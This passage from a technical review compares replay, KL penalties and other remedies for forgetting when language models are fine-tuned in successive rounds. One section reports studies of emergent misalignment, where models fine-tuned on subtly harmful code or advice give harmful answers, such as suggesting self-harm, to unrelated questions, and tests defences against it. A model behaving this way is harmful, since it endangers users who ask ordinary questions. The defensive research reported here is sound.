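where π₀ is the initial policy. In other words, RL finds the perfect policy nearest to where it started, even without an explicit penalty. The divergence here is reverse KL, while the best predictor in the experiments was forward KL.

The main statement assumes a finite set of answers, a reward of 0 or 1, and a convex family of policies. The detailed version also assumes that the policies form an exponential family, in which log-probabilities are linear in the weights apart from a normalising term, and that this family contains a perfect policy. Training must also complete the second operation every time, or the errors from not completing it must have a finite sum.

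Neural networks do not generally form an exponential family, so RL may not reach the exact minimum, as the researchers acknowledge. The condition on errors can also fail, because an RL program usually takes one small step before it samples again. In the three-answer example, if each answer has one adjustable score and training takes very small exact gradient steps, each step raises a correct answer's score in proportion to its current probability, so B gains faster than C. When the model reaches 99% accuracy, the odds of B against C have risen from 3:1 to about 24:1. The divergence is then 1.02 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.86 for that accuracy. RL misses the nearest solution here but ends much closer to the old model than SFT on C would.

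### A weaker relation in other experiments

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026, *Retaining by Doing*) confirmed that models forget less with RL than with SFT, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, then tested them on the other tasks as well as on harder mathematics and safety. SFT on general knowledge raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tests by 38.5. GRPO raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests.

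Across all their models, methods and datasets, however, the correlation between forward KL and forgetting was only 0.52, which means a straight line explains 27% of the variance. The results for Qwen-2.5-1.5B show why the relation is weak. Each cell gives the divergence on the new task, followed by the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

| Training method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Countdown |
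|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the initial model's correct answers | 25.0; 3.0 | 3.0; 14.0 | 896.1; 19.5 |
| SFT on a larger model's correct answers | 47.8; 6.2 | 9.2; 11.9 | 846.6; 29.5 |
| GRPO | 1.5; 0.6 | 0.4; 0.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

On every task, GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. The relationship was less consistent between the two SFT methods. On general knowledge, the one with the larger divergence forgot less.

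Divergence predicts forgetting even less reliably across tasks. GRPO diverged by 34.9 on Countdown and lost less than a point, while SFT on the model's own answers diverged by 3.0 on general knowledge and lost 14 points. Differences in answer length may explain part of this, because KL divergence adds up over tokens. Divergence can therefore help a developer compare runs on one task, but a fixed threshold is unlikely to work for all tasks.

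The first row of the table also poses a problem for the account in *RL's Razor*. Correct answers sampled from the initial model come from the nearest distribution that the theorem describes, so training on them should work like training on the oracle labels. Yet SFT on them moved the model a long way and caused severe forgetting. A likely reason is that Chen, Razin and colleagues sampled only five answers per prompt and trained on the correct ones for two passes, so the model could learn those particular answers instead of the distribution behind them. This is much less of a problem in the digit task, which had only ten possible labels. When Chen, Razin and colleagues sampled new answers from the current model before each pass, SFT caused little or no forgetting.

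Results are even less consistent when models learn facts from documents. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) compared divergence on the new documents with declines in mathematics and instruction-following performance. Across two models and two sets of documents, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, but each was based on only six results, too few to confirm or rule out a relation.

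Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, used the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a similar science task. Their RL model kept more of its old abilities than their SFT model, even though it diverged further from the original model. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads in the original model's circuit for the task, compared with 52% for SFT. But they started RL from the SFT model instead of the original one, so this is not a direct replication.

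### Other explanations for RL's advantage

Chen, Razin and colleagues explain the advantage by divergence from an ideal *target* policy instead of the old model. SFT minimises KL(target || current), while RL with a KL penalty minimises KL(current || target), as derived earlier. SFT is usually expected to retain more, because its objective spreads probability over everything in the target, while RL's objective can concentrate it on one part.

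A test of this expectation used bell curves. The target had an old peak for existing knowledge and a new peak for the new task. When the model had only one peak, SFT retained slightly more, as expected. By the time it covered 90% of the new peak, it had lost 64% of its overlap with the old one, compared with 70% for RL. When the model had two peaks, RL moved the second onto the new target and left the first largely intact, while SFT moved probability away from the old peak and lost 12% of the overlap. A language model already produces many kinds of answer, so the two-peak case is probably closer to practice.

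*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a stronger version of the SFT result. If a model is a mixture of an old and a new component and SFT uses only new data, the best weight for the old component is zero. The proof leaves out the prompt, which a language model normally uses to determine which kind of answer to give. RL's protection against forgetting is also limited, since models trained with RL began to forget when Chen, Razin and colleagues placed the new target further from the model's second peak.

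In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attribute RL's lower forgetting to which examples the model learns from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven sets of questions about images in turn. Average forgetting was 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO, an RL method. GRPO scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, so it makes no reward-driven update when all the answers are right or all are wrong. SFT pushes the model towards the supplied answer even if the question is far beyond its ability. However, the learning rate for SFT was ten times higher, which may account for some of the gap.

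Results with REINFORCE, which does not compare answers within a group, are evidence against this explanation. In experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues, it learned less than GRPO but also forgot little on most tasks. However, REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 still learns nothing from a prompt when every sampled answer is wrong, so the comparison doesn't rule out a benefit from skipping questions that are too hard.

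On-policy data alone is not enough to prevent forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two on-policy methods, GRPO and a form of self-distillation. In self-distillation, the model writes an answer, and a teacher, which is a copy of the model that also sees feedback, supplies target probabilities for every token. Training covered mathematics, science, tool use and coding, in that order. With a frozen teacher, self-distillation raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4% in the first round, but the score had fallen to 34.4% by the last. When the teacher was updated along with the model, training collapsed in the third round. GRPO ended above the original model in every category. Self-distillation also changed the model's weights and answers more than GRPO did, which fits the view that the total change in the model matters, whatever the source of the data.

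### Does RL still need a KL penalty?

The models trained with RL in *RL's Razor* forgot little, even without a KL penalty. Chen, Razin and colleagues tested the penalty by running GRPO with the KL coefficient β set to 0.05 and to 0. The trade-off between learning and forgetting was similar with and without the penalty, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. On-policy training apparently prevents much of the forgetting that developers might expect the penalty to prevent.

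This helps explain why developers can remove the KL penalty when training reasoning models, as GLM-5's developers did. The RL algorithms DAPO and GSPO also omit it. Developers omit the penalty to make learning faster or better, so these choices are not evidence that it never helps retention.

Removing the KL penalty can also have side effects. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, final accuracy on the seven tasks was 60.0% with the penalty and 59.5% without it, but the runs without it became unstable on the last three tasks and needed several restarts. The models were also tested on POPE, which measures whether a model reports objects that are not in a picture. When they used written reasoning, their score fell from 86.6% to 74.2% without the penalty and rose to 88.5% with it. When they answered directly, the version without the penalty did better.

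A KL penalty can help more in supervised training, where nothing else keeps the model close to the old one, but its effects vary. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained models on synthetic news with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.1. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the mathematics score from 37.2% to 23.9%, while fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it only to 36.2%. The penalty also made the model learn less of the news, scoring 37.4% instead of 44.6%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the mathematics score fell from 49.9% to 24.5% without the penalty and to 27.6% with it.

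RL also needed no extra safeguard against forgetting in robot models. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, fine-tuned pretrained robot models on sequences of tasks using on-policy RL and LoRA. Average forgetting was at most one percentage point on three benchmarks. Elastic weight consolidation did not consistently improve retention, and on one benchmark it reduced final success from 81.2% to 66.1%. Removing any one of pretraining, LoRA or on-policy RL increased forgetting.

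### Low divergence on new prompts is not a guarantee

The two-weight example shows that a model can forget the old task without this being detectable on the new task's inputs. The weights (1, 0) and (1, −1) give the same output on those inputs, so no measurement there can distinguish them, and both have a divergence of 0.5 nats from the starting model. But only (1, −1) still solves the old task.

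The relation in *RL's Razor* therefore usually holds when networks are trained, but it doesn't have to. A plausible cause is that old and new tasks share many weights. In the digit experiment, updates that caused a larger divergence on the digits also tended to move the weights in a direction that raised the loss on clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still lack a mechanism to explain this.

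Divergence on *old* prompts does give a guarantee. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, prove that

change in average old-task reward ≤ B × √(K/2).

The average reward on old prompts can fall by at most B√(K/2), where B is the range of possible rewards and K is the forward KL divergence over whole answers, averaged over those prompts. With rewards between 0 and 1 and K = 0.02 nats, accuracy can fall by at most 10 percentage points. At K = 2 the bound is 100 points, which rules nothing out. A small K therefore rules out serious forgetting, but K can also be large when the model has changed only its wording. Constraining predictions on old data, as in *Forgetting in Language Models*, directly limits K.

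Luo, Wang and colleagues also show that RL can cause a lot of forgetting. They suspected that earlier tests were too easy because models may have seen similar questions in pretraining, so they chose five recent visual reasoning tasks that the models initially did poorly on. The table gives average accuracy for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | Just after learning each task | After the last task |
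|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty on new prompts | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The KL penalty helped this model somewhat, but across three model sizes it reduced learning without reliably improving the final score. CPO, the paper's own method, uses neither old data nor a KL penalty on new prompts. After each round, it marks the weights that moved most and penalises changes to them in later rounds. CPO kept divergence on old prompts much lower than GSPO did. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave a final score of only 56.2%, so most of the benefit came from the choice of weights.

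## Which settings do the two remedies add, and how do they interact?

A developer who fine-tunes without replay or a KL penalty mainly has to choose a learning rate and a number of training steps. The two remedies add at least nine more settings. These affect one another, so a value that worked in one experiment can fail in the next.

### What goes wrong at each extreme

| Setting | At one extreme | At the other |
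|---|---|---|
| Replay ratio (ρ) | Low: the few old examples cover little and give a noisy gradient | High: most of the compute goes to old data |
| Replay weight (λ) | Low: the old loss hardly counts | High: the model learns the new task slowly and may memorise a small store |
| Store size | Small: the model memorises the store | Large: storage, privacy and licensing become harder |
| Selection rule | Uniform: the program replays many examples the model still gets right | Selective: scoring examples takes compute and adds more settings |
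| KL coefficient (β) | Low: the model drifts and forgets | High: the model stays near the reference and learns little |
| KL direction | Reverse: the penalty for dropping an old answer is limited | Forward: the penalty has no limit, so old mistakes are hard to remove |
| Reference model | Initialisation: the penalty resists what earlier rounds taught | Previous round's model: small changes add up over the rounds |
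| Steps between resets | Few: the model can drift far | Many: the penalty can stop further learning |
| Inputs for the penalty | New prompts: the penalty opposes the new task and protects old ones only indirectly | Old prompts: the developer needs a store or a substitute |
| Learning rate | Low: training takes many more steps | High: the model forgets more, or training collapses |
| Training steps | Few: the model has not finished learning, or has not recovered from the drop at the start of the round | Many: forgetting continues for little gain |

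Even two options per row would give 2,048 combinations, and elaborate methods add more settings. The replay schedule of Lu and colleagues has seven of its own: three for the gaps between replay sessions, three for how the replay ratio declines, and one for priorities. Other settings control the memory strength of each example.

Several settings work in pairs. *Forgetting in Language Models* used a replay batch a quarter of the size of the new batch (ρ = 0.25) in most experiments. In the mathematics experiment, λ was 10, so each replayed sequence counted 40 times as much as a new one. Copying ρ without λ would give far less protection against forgetting.

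β and the reset interval are another pair, since frequent resets weaken the total restraint. Ackermann and colleagues varied the interval while training a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise posts for 1,500 steps. Longer intervals gave more true quality for the same divergence. This fits the theory, which assumes that the model gets close to the best policy before each reset.

### Why a published β may not transfer

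The KL coefficient, β, converts divergence in nats into units of reward or loss, so its effect depends on the scale of the divergence and of the reward or loss. In RL, the best policy depends on reward and β only through their ratio. Multiplying every reward by ten therefore has the same effect as dividing β by ten, unless the program normalises rewards first. Programs also differ in whether they sum the divergence over an answer's tokens or average it. For a 200-token answer, averaging makes the penalty 200 times weaker than summing.

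Published KL penalty coefficients vary. *Scaling Up RL* used 0.0001, and the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) gives 0.04 for the RL stage of an early Qwen model.

In some RL experiments, β barely affects the score. In *Echo Chamber* (2025), 150-million-parameter models trained with RL on mathematics scored about as well with β = 0 as with β = 0.001. But with weak or no regularisation, the models converged on a single answer format, a style of code they had seen in pretraining. Only a high β prevented this convergence, which accuracy alone would not have revealed.

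Whether the KL penalty is useful also depends on the starting model. *Scaling Up RL* notes that arguments for dropping the penalty often concern base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning. Its experiments started from a reasoning model, and the penalty still helped keep training stable and answers varied. In successive rounds, the starting model has always had some fine-tuning, so this case is more relevant.

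### A grid of replay ratios and KL coefficients

Riemer and colleagues tested every combination of four replay ratios (0, 1, 3 and 7) and four KL coefficients (0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1). They used instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Riemer and colleagues trained the models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which learns a correction to a weight matrix W as the product of two thin matrices, B and A. A 2,048 × 2,048 matrix W holds about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they hold about 131,000. The researchers applied these corrections to some of the attention matrices and trained less than 0.5% as many weights as the model contains. BA can still change every entry of W, so LoRA does not by itself prevent forgetting.

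The five new tasks were simplifying text, replying with empathy, writing a question that a passage answers, explaining why two sentences are unrelated, and writing headlines. Each had 1,000 training examples. The researchers repeated every combination with seven random seeds, for 2,240 runs in all. The penalty was the reverse KL divergence from the original model on the new task's inputs, and the replayed examples were passages of public web text.

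They measured forgetting as the fall in the average score on six general benchmarks. For the new task, they scored how closely the model's answers resembled the reference answers. The models averaged about 81 on this score before fine-tuning. The table shows averages over the four model sizes.

| β | Forgetting, no replay | New-task gain, no replay | Forgetting, ρ = 1 | New-task gain, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
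| 0 | 15.4 | 2.5 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1.8 | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.4 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's average on the general benchmarks to 47.4, slightly below the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average before fine-tuning.

Replay and a weak KL penalty seem to reduce forgetting independently. Replay alone left 35% of the original forgetting, and the penalty alone, at β = 0.001, left 55%. If the two effects multiplied, using both would leave 19%, or 2.9 points, which is close to the measured 2.8. Using both did not reduce performance on the new task.

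Preventing forgetting with a stronger KL penalty takes less compute than using replay, but it reduces learning. With β = 0.01 and no replay, the models forgot less than with replay and the penalty combined, but they gained about 30% less on the new task. Replay at ρ = 1 roughly doubles the training compute, while the penalty adds little when training uses LoRA.

Adding more replay hardly helped. Without a penalty, forgetting was 4.6 points at ρ = 3 and 4.9 at ρ = 7, even though these runs took four and eight times as much compute as plain fine-tuning. Replaying web text may not protect some of the tested abilities, no matter how much is replayed.

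The best β also depended on model size. With ρ = 1 and β = 0.001, forgetting was 1.3 points for the smallest model and 5.3 for the largest. A developer who tunes β on a small model to save compute could choose a penalty that is too weak for the large one.

Every run was a single round, so the grid does not show how errors accumulate. If each of five rounds lowered the score by another 2.8 points, the total drop would be 14, nearly as much as in one round without either remedy. The actual total could be smaller, for example because each round puts the same general abilities at risk, or larger if later rounds also damage what the model learned in earlier ones. Riemer and colleagues also kept the learning rate fixed, at a value they chose in preliminary runs on the 3-billion-parameter model.

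### Learning rate and training steps

Comparing learning rates can mislead if the runs learn different amounts, so Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models on Spanish at different learning rates until they all reached the same Spanish loss. The models had 6 million parameters and had been pretrained on English until the loss reached 3.2 nats per token.

Models fine-tuned at lower learning rates forgot less English, both with and without replay, but needed more steps. Once the rate was low enough, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. A high learning rate during pretraining also reduced later forgetting, but someone fine-tuning a released model can't change that rate.

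The earlier distinction between suppressed and eroded abilities may explain the diminishing returns, though nobody has tested this directly. Under the scaling found with the artificial grammar, if halving the learning rate also doubles the number of steps, suppression stays the same while erosion halves. Lower rates would then reduce erosion but leave some suppression that only replay or a penalty on old inputs can prevent.

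Replay removed most of the need for low learning rates. When the researchers mixed English and Spanish sequences in each batch, the models could train at a high rate and reach the Spanish target much sooner, without the forgetting that high rates otherwise cause. Replay takes more compute per step but can shorten the whole run.

Even with replay, the learning rate can be too high. *GeRe* (2025) reports that both plain fine-tuning and ordinary replay remained sensitive to the learning rate when language models trained on new tasks, and that higher rates damaged the models' general knowledge. The modified form of replay that *GeRe* introduces tolerated much higher rates. In the English–Spanish experiment, the replayed text came from the same distribution as the pretraining data, which is a closer match than most developers can get.

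The learning rate can also matter far more than the KL coefficient β. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes an online learning system, found that β had minimal impact on final performance, while the learning rate and the maximum age of the replayed data mattered most. Replay here means reusing the model's own recent outputs for several updates, and old outputs are a problem because the model has changed since producing them. Learning rates that were too high made training collapse within one or two stages of the data stream, and rates that were too low left the model unable to adapt before the next stage.

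None of these settings can help a model that has no spare capacity for new information. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 6-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter, and compared it with one trained on 20 tokens per parameter. With a KL penalty, the lightly trained model learned Spanish without losing English. The heavily trained model learned Spanish only by losing English, and under a strong penalty, heavily trained models failed to reach the Spanish target within 100 passes over the data.

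Larger models forgot less than smaller ones at equal pretraining loss, but more in the grid. The two results are not directly comparable, because Riemer and colleagues compared released models with different starting abilities and trained them all at the same learning rate.

### InstructGPT and the limits of a stronger penalty

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), gave an early comparison of replay with a stronger KL penalty. On SQuAD v2, a reading test, the pretrained 175-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 when given a few examples in the prompt, and the RL-trained version scored 52.0. For translation from French, the score fell from 39.9 to 26.6.

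The added loss on pretraining text, whose weight corresponds to λ, restored the reading score to 69.9 and the translation score to 36.8. For the smallest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, weights of 20 or more reversed the drops in the tracked reading scores. The reward fell as the weight rose, but a single value, 27.8, worked well for all model sizes.

They then removed the pretraining text and tried to repair the same losses by raising β. They also used the pretrained model as the reference. At β = 2.0, a hundred times the default, the losses remained and the reward dropped sharply.

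The inputs explain much of this result. The penalty compared the two models on the RL prompts, while the pretraining text exercised the abilities the model was losing. A penalty on new inputs had the same weakness in the two-weight example. The experiment therefore shows the limits of a KL penalty on new prompts, but it provides little evidence about a penalty on old text, which has worked well in more recent experiments.

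The KL penalty was still needed when pretraining text was mixed into the training data. With the mix, human ratings were best when the penalty's weight, β, was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor at both 0 and 2. The mix also made the learning rate less critical. Without it, every run of the two smaller models at a learning rate above about 0.000008 diverged.

The developers also varied the amount of pretraining text while keeping its weight fixed, which separates the effect of ρ from that of λ. With four pretraining examples for each RL example, the loss on pretraining text often rose during the run. Preliminary runs with 32 gave better human ratings but took several times as long. The developers chose eight, which doubled the training time. When they doubled the number of RL episodes, some of the forgetting returned. Both reading scores started above the pretrained model's scores and ended slightly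 below them.

In 2023, Qwen's developers reported that, with their reward model, the KL penalty was enough to protect common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension, but not coding and mathematics. They too added pretraining text. They found that giving this text a large weight interfered with learning from the reward, while a small weight did little to reduce forgetting.

### A theory of why replay changes the outcome

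*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a simplified one-layer transformer learns facts. Each fact links a subject and a relation to an answer, such as a person's name and "major" to "Math". The model learns an attention weight for each token and a score for how strongly that token supports each possible answer.

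Without a safeguard, the scores converge to values that depend only on the new data. The influence of the starting weights decays exponentially, so the model eventually loses the old facts.

They then add the elastic weight consolidation penalty, multiplied by k/2, and conclude that the penalty changes how fast the model forgets but not where the model ends up.

That conclusion needs a qualification, because the penalty does move the end point, though hardly at all for weights with low importance. Suppose a single weight w with importance ω starts at 0, the new loss is ½(w − 1)², and k is 1. Training then ends at 1/(1 + ω) instead of 1, which is 0.5 if ω is 1 and 0.99 if ω is 0.01. Wang and colleagues argue that the model retains old knowledge about a token only if all the relevant weights are important, and that this will not happen when the model stores many facts.

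Replay changes the target itself. If a share α of the training data is new, the best prediction from a token becomes

(1 − α) × average over its old answers + α × average over its new answers.

Suppose the name "John" occurs with four majors in the old data and four different ones in the new data. Without replay, the old majors end with no support from "John". With 10% replay (ρ = 0.11), each old major keeps a 2.5% share, which is small, but other tokens, such as the surname, can then help the model select the right one.

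The researchers tested these predictions on language models with up to 500 million parameters, using invented biographies of 120,000 people. Elastic weight consolidation slowed forgetting at first but did not change the final result. Replay preserved a substantial amount of old knowledge, even at 10% of the data. Replaying one biography of every person reduced forgetting noticeably more than replaying two biographies of half the people.

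The quality of replayed text could matter more than its quantity. When the old model generated this text from random snippets of the new data, raising the share of replayed text from 10% to 50% improved accuracy on the first token of old answers from 11.0% to 19.0%. Using the snippets that received the most attention instead gave 22.0% accuracy with 10% replay.

The analysis covers only penalties on weights, so its conclusion does not apply to a KL penalty on old text, which changes where training ends up much as replay does.

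### Do the remedies also preserve safe behaviour?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples can make it behave harmfully on unrelated questions, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm in response to an everyday question. One partial explanation is that the model forgets its earlier safety training.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty or interleaved data could prevent this. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of about 6,000 subtly harmful answers, covering code, law, medicine and security. They computed the KL penalty on these same examples, with β = 0.1, and interleaved 5% harmless examples from a public instruction dataset (ρ = 0.05).

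Another language model judged the answers. In the table, harmful answers within the trained domain measure how well the model learned what it was taught. The figures are averages over the four datasets.

| Method | Harmful answers to general questions | Harmful answers in the trained domain | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
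| Interleaving, random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Interleaving, original model's answers | 1.9% | 36.6% | 14.5% |
| Interleaving, selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Both remedies greatly reduced the general harm. The KL penalty also kept answers coherent but blocked about half of the new learning, while interleaving blocked none. The selected examples were non-refusal answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than the original model did. On a 32-billion-parameter version, the penalty worked better than interleaving, with 2.8% of answers harmful, compared with 4.5% when interleaving selected examples. Each score comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

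The usable range of β was narrow and depended on the data. For insecure code, β = 0.03 cut general harm from 4.0% to 0.5% with almost no loss of learning. For legal advice, the same value only reduced harm from 25.3% to 18.4%. At β = 0.3 the harm disappeared, but the model learned almost nothing about the domain.

A KL penalty on new inputs seems to interfere with learning most when the new task contradicts what the model already does on those inputs, and much less when the model simply lacks the skill. In one of two harmless tasks, the researchers changed the meaning of arithmetic symbols, for example by swapping plus and times. Plain fine-tuning reached 30–38% accuracy on these problems, while training with the penalty reached at most 1%. The other task was answering questions in Faroese, which the model could not do at first. Accuracy on that task was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without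 it.

In RL on school mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% without a KL penalty. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1 it reached 87.7%, with 0.3 only 78.3%, and with 1.0 it fell to 61.3%. Interleaving supervised batches of harmless examples did not reduce accuracy.

Kaczér and colleagues cite an earlier finding that training with a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment, but the misalignment appeared after a small amount of further training without the penalty. A safeguard used in one round may therefore protect the model only if later rounds also use it.

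### Choosing settings when future rounds are unknown

Researchers often tune a method by running a whole sequence of tasks with many settings and keeping the best. A developer in round one can't do this because the later data doesn't exist yet. The thesis *Continual Learning* (2020) therefore says to choose settings using only present and past tasks, and to test a method on a different sequence from the one used to design it.

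Breaking this rule makes methods look better than they are. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, Cha and Cho (2024) tuned image-classification methods on one sequence of tasks and tested them on another with the same structure but different data. For each method, they tried 30 random combinations of settings, each with five task orders. Across more than 8,000 experiments, most of the leading methods did not reach their reported performance, and the newest ones tended to do worst. Developers can use the same protocol by building a simulated sequence from available data, tuning on it, and carrying the settings over to the real sequence.

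Another approach tunes each round as it arrives. *A continual learning survey* (2019) describes a procedure that needs no old data:

1. Fine-tune without a safeguard at several learning rates, and keep the rate with the best accuracy on the new task.
2. Train again at that rate with a very strong safeguard.
3. If accuracy is more than a fraction p below the best from step 1, weaken the safeguard by a fixed factor and repeat.

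The survey's experiments set p to 0.2 and halved the strength each time. If plain fine-tuning reaches 80% accuracy, the search stops at the first strength that reaches 64%, and the next round starts its search from that strength. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) uses the same method but requires 95% of plain fine-tuning's accuracy. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) extends the method to approaches with several settings.

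This procedure guarantees a level of learning but does not measure or limit forgetting. Maximising the new-task score would be worse. In the main table from Riemer and colleagues, this would mean choosing β = 0.001 without replay, which has the highest gain but 8.4 points of forgetting.

*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* (Lee, Hellan and colleagues, 2024) compares several ways to tune settings for image classification with replay: on the first task only, on each current task, on current and past tasks together, or on the whole sequence in advance. None was consistently better than the others, but tuning on the first task requires much less training. With 16 combinations of settings and ten rounds, it takes about 26 rounds of training, compared with about 160 for the other options.

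Their tasks were mostly made by dividing one image collection into equal parts, so settings that suited the first task probably suited the rest. Rounds of language-model training can differ much more, as the results for insecure code and legal advice show. Tuning the settings in round one is a reasonable start, but they need to be checked again in later rounds.

### A worked tuning procedure

The following procedure first sets a limit on the tolerated loss on old tasks, then searches for the settings under which the model learns the most within that limit. The numbers come from the grid by Riemer and colleagues.

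1. **Set a limit for the whole sequence.** Choose tests for the abilities that matter, score the initialisation on them, and decide how much loss is acceptable after the last round. Suppose the limit is 3 points and the developer plans three rounds. As a cautious starting point, allow 1 point per round. Repeat one run with different seeds to check that random variation is smaller than that.

2. **Fix what does not need a search.** Keep all the old data if possible and sample it uniformly. Measure the KL penalty on old prompts if there are any. Otherwise, use new prompts and expect less protection.

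3. **Find a learning rate.** Fine-tune without a safeguard at three or four rates and note the best new-task score. This is the standard for judging how much learning the safeguards cost.

4. **Search a small grid in round one.** Try β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01, each with ρ at 0 and 1. Only one of these six combinations stays within 1 point: β = 0.01 with replay, which gains 1.5 on the new task. If this were the only round, the full 3 points would be available, and β = 0.001 with replay would gain 2.6. Planning for further rounds therefore costs about 40% of the gain.

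5. **Use the model that will go into service.** The averages hide large differences. For the 14-billion-parameter model, β = 0.001 with replay loses 5.3 points, so it fails even the 3-point limit.

6. **Try a different learning rate with the chosen settings.** Replay may permit a higher one. If forgetting is still too high, a lower rate with more steps may help.

7. **Recheck in every later round.** Add the previous round's task to the tests and start with the settings from last time. Compare the result with the initialisation as well as with the previous model, because small losses can add up. If old tasks lose too much, raise β or add replay. If the new-task score falls well below that of a short run without safeguards, halve β.

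8. **Keep some test questions out of the search.** The best of many runs looks better than it is, so use fresh questions to decide whether the final model is acceptable.

If no combination meets both limits, the developer can accept less learning in that round or retrain from the initialisation on all the data, which takes more compute.

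## When does sequential fine-tuning match retraining from initialisation?

A developer who has kept all the old data can always retrain from the initialisation. Sequential fine-tuning is the better choice only if it uses fewer resources and produces a model about as good. Several studies have compared the two, but they differ in how they measure resource use and what they count as a match.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

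A fair comparison gives both routes the same data, the same total compute and the same tuning effort.

Data is the hardest to equalise. A sequential model that replays from a small store learns from fewer distinct examples than a retrained one. Pooling all the data can also favour the larger datasets, because uniform sampling draws from them more often. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a study of robot models, therefore sampled every task equally often in the joint run. To equalise compute, it trained both models for a total of 24,000 steps, with the sequential model spending 4,000 on the first task and 5,000 on each of the next four.

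Replay complicates the count because it can either add training steps or replace new examples. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) use it to replace new examples. With 5% replay and a budget of 100 billion tokens, their model trains on 95 billion new tokens and 5 billion old ones.

Tuning effort matters because a change that helps the sequential model may also help the retrained one. Verwimp, Hacohen and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Twice as Fast*, checked for this in image classification. Their modified continued training reached the accuracy of ordinary retraining 5.3 times as fast. When they gave the retrained network the most useful of these modifications, the speedup fell to 4.3 times.

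### What counts as a match

Two models can match on the new task, on old tasks or on both, so an average over all tasks is not enough to compare them. A difference in scores also has to be larger than the noise to count as a mismatch. For example, *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* treats differences below 0.46 points as noise.

A forgetting score compares a model only with its own earlier scores, so a low score doesn't mean the model matches one retrained from initialisation. The forgetting scores that Chen and colleagues report for On-Policy Replay, for example, don't show how well a model retrained on all eight tasks would have done.

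### What each route costs

Suppose each of T rounds brings N new examples, and every run makes one pass over its data. Retraining after every round, which took 55 batches in the earlier ten-round example, processes

N × T(T + 1)/2

examples. Sequential fine-tuning with replay processes

(1 + ρ) × N × T.

A KL penalty adds a forward pass of the reference model, which Bai and colleagues count as a third of the compute for training on an example. The table gives the totals for ten rounds, in units of the compute for training on N examples.

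| Route over ten rounds | No KL penalty | KL penalty on replayed examples | KL penalty on all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain after every round | 55 | – | – |
| Sequential, ρ = 1 | 20 | 23.3 | 26.7 |
| Sequential, ρ = 0.05 | 10.5 | 10.7 | 14 |
| Retrain once, after the last round | 10 | – | – |

If a forward pass takes as much compute as a backward pass, as Riemer and colleagues assume, the last column rises to 30 and 15.75. The formula also counts replay in the first round. If there is nothing to replay yet, the sequential totals without a penalty fall slightly, to 19 and 10.45.

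Sequential fine-tuning saves compute only if the developer needs the intermediate models. If nobody will use the models from rounds one to nine (the last row), the developer can wait and train once on everything, which takes less compute than any sequential run with replay. A developer who needs just two models, after rounds five and ten, can retrain twice, for a total of 5N + 10N = 15N. That is less than sequential fine-tuning at ρ = 1 but more than at ρ = 0.05.

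The number of rounds matters too. At ρ = 1, both routes require 6N of training over three rounds, and sequential fine-tuning requires less only from the fourth round onward.

A fixed ρ has a drawback, which is that each earlier round gets a smaller share of the replay as rounds accumulate. A developer can instead replay a constant fraction c of every earlier round's data. The total is then

N × T + c × N × T(T − 1)/2,

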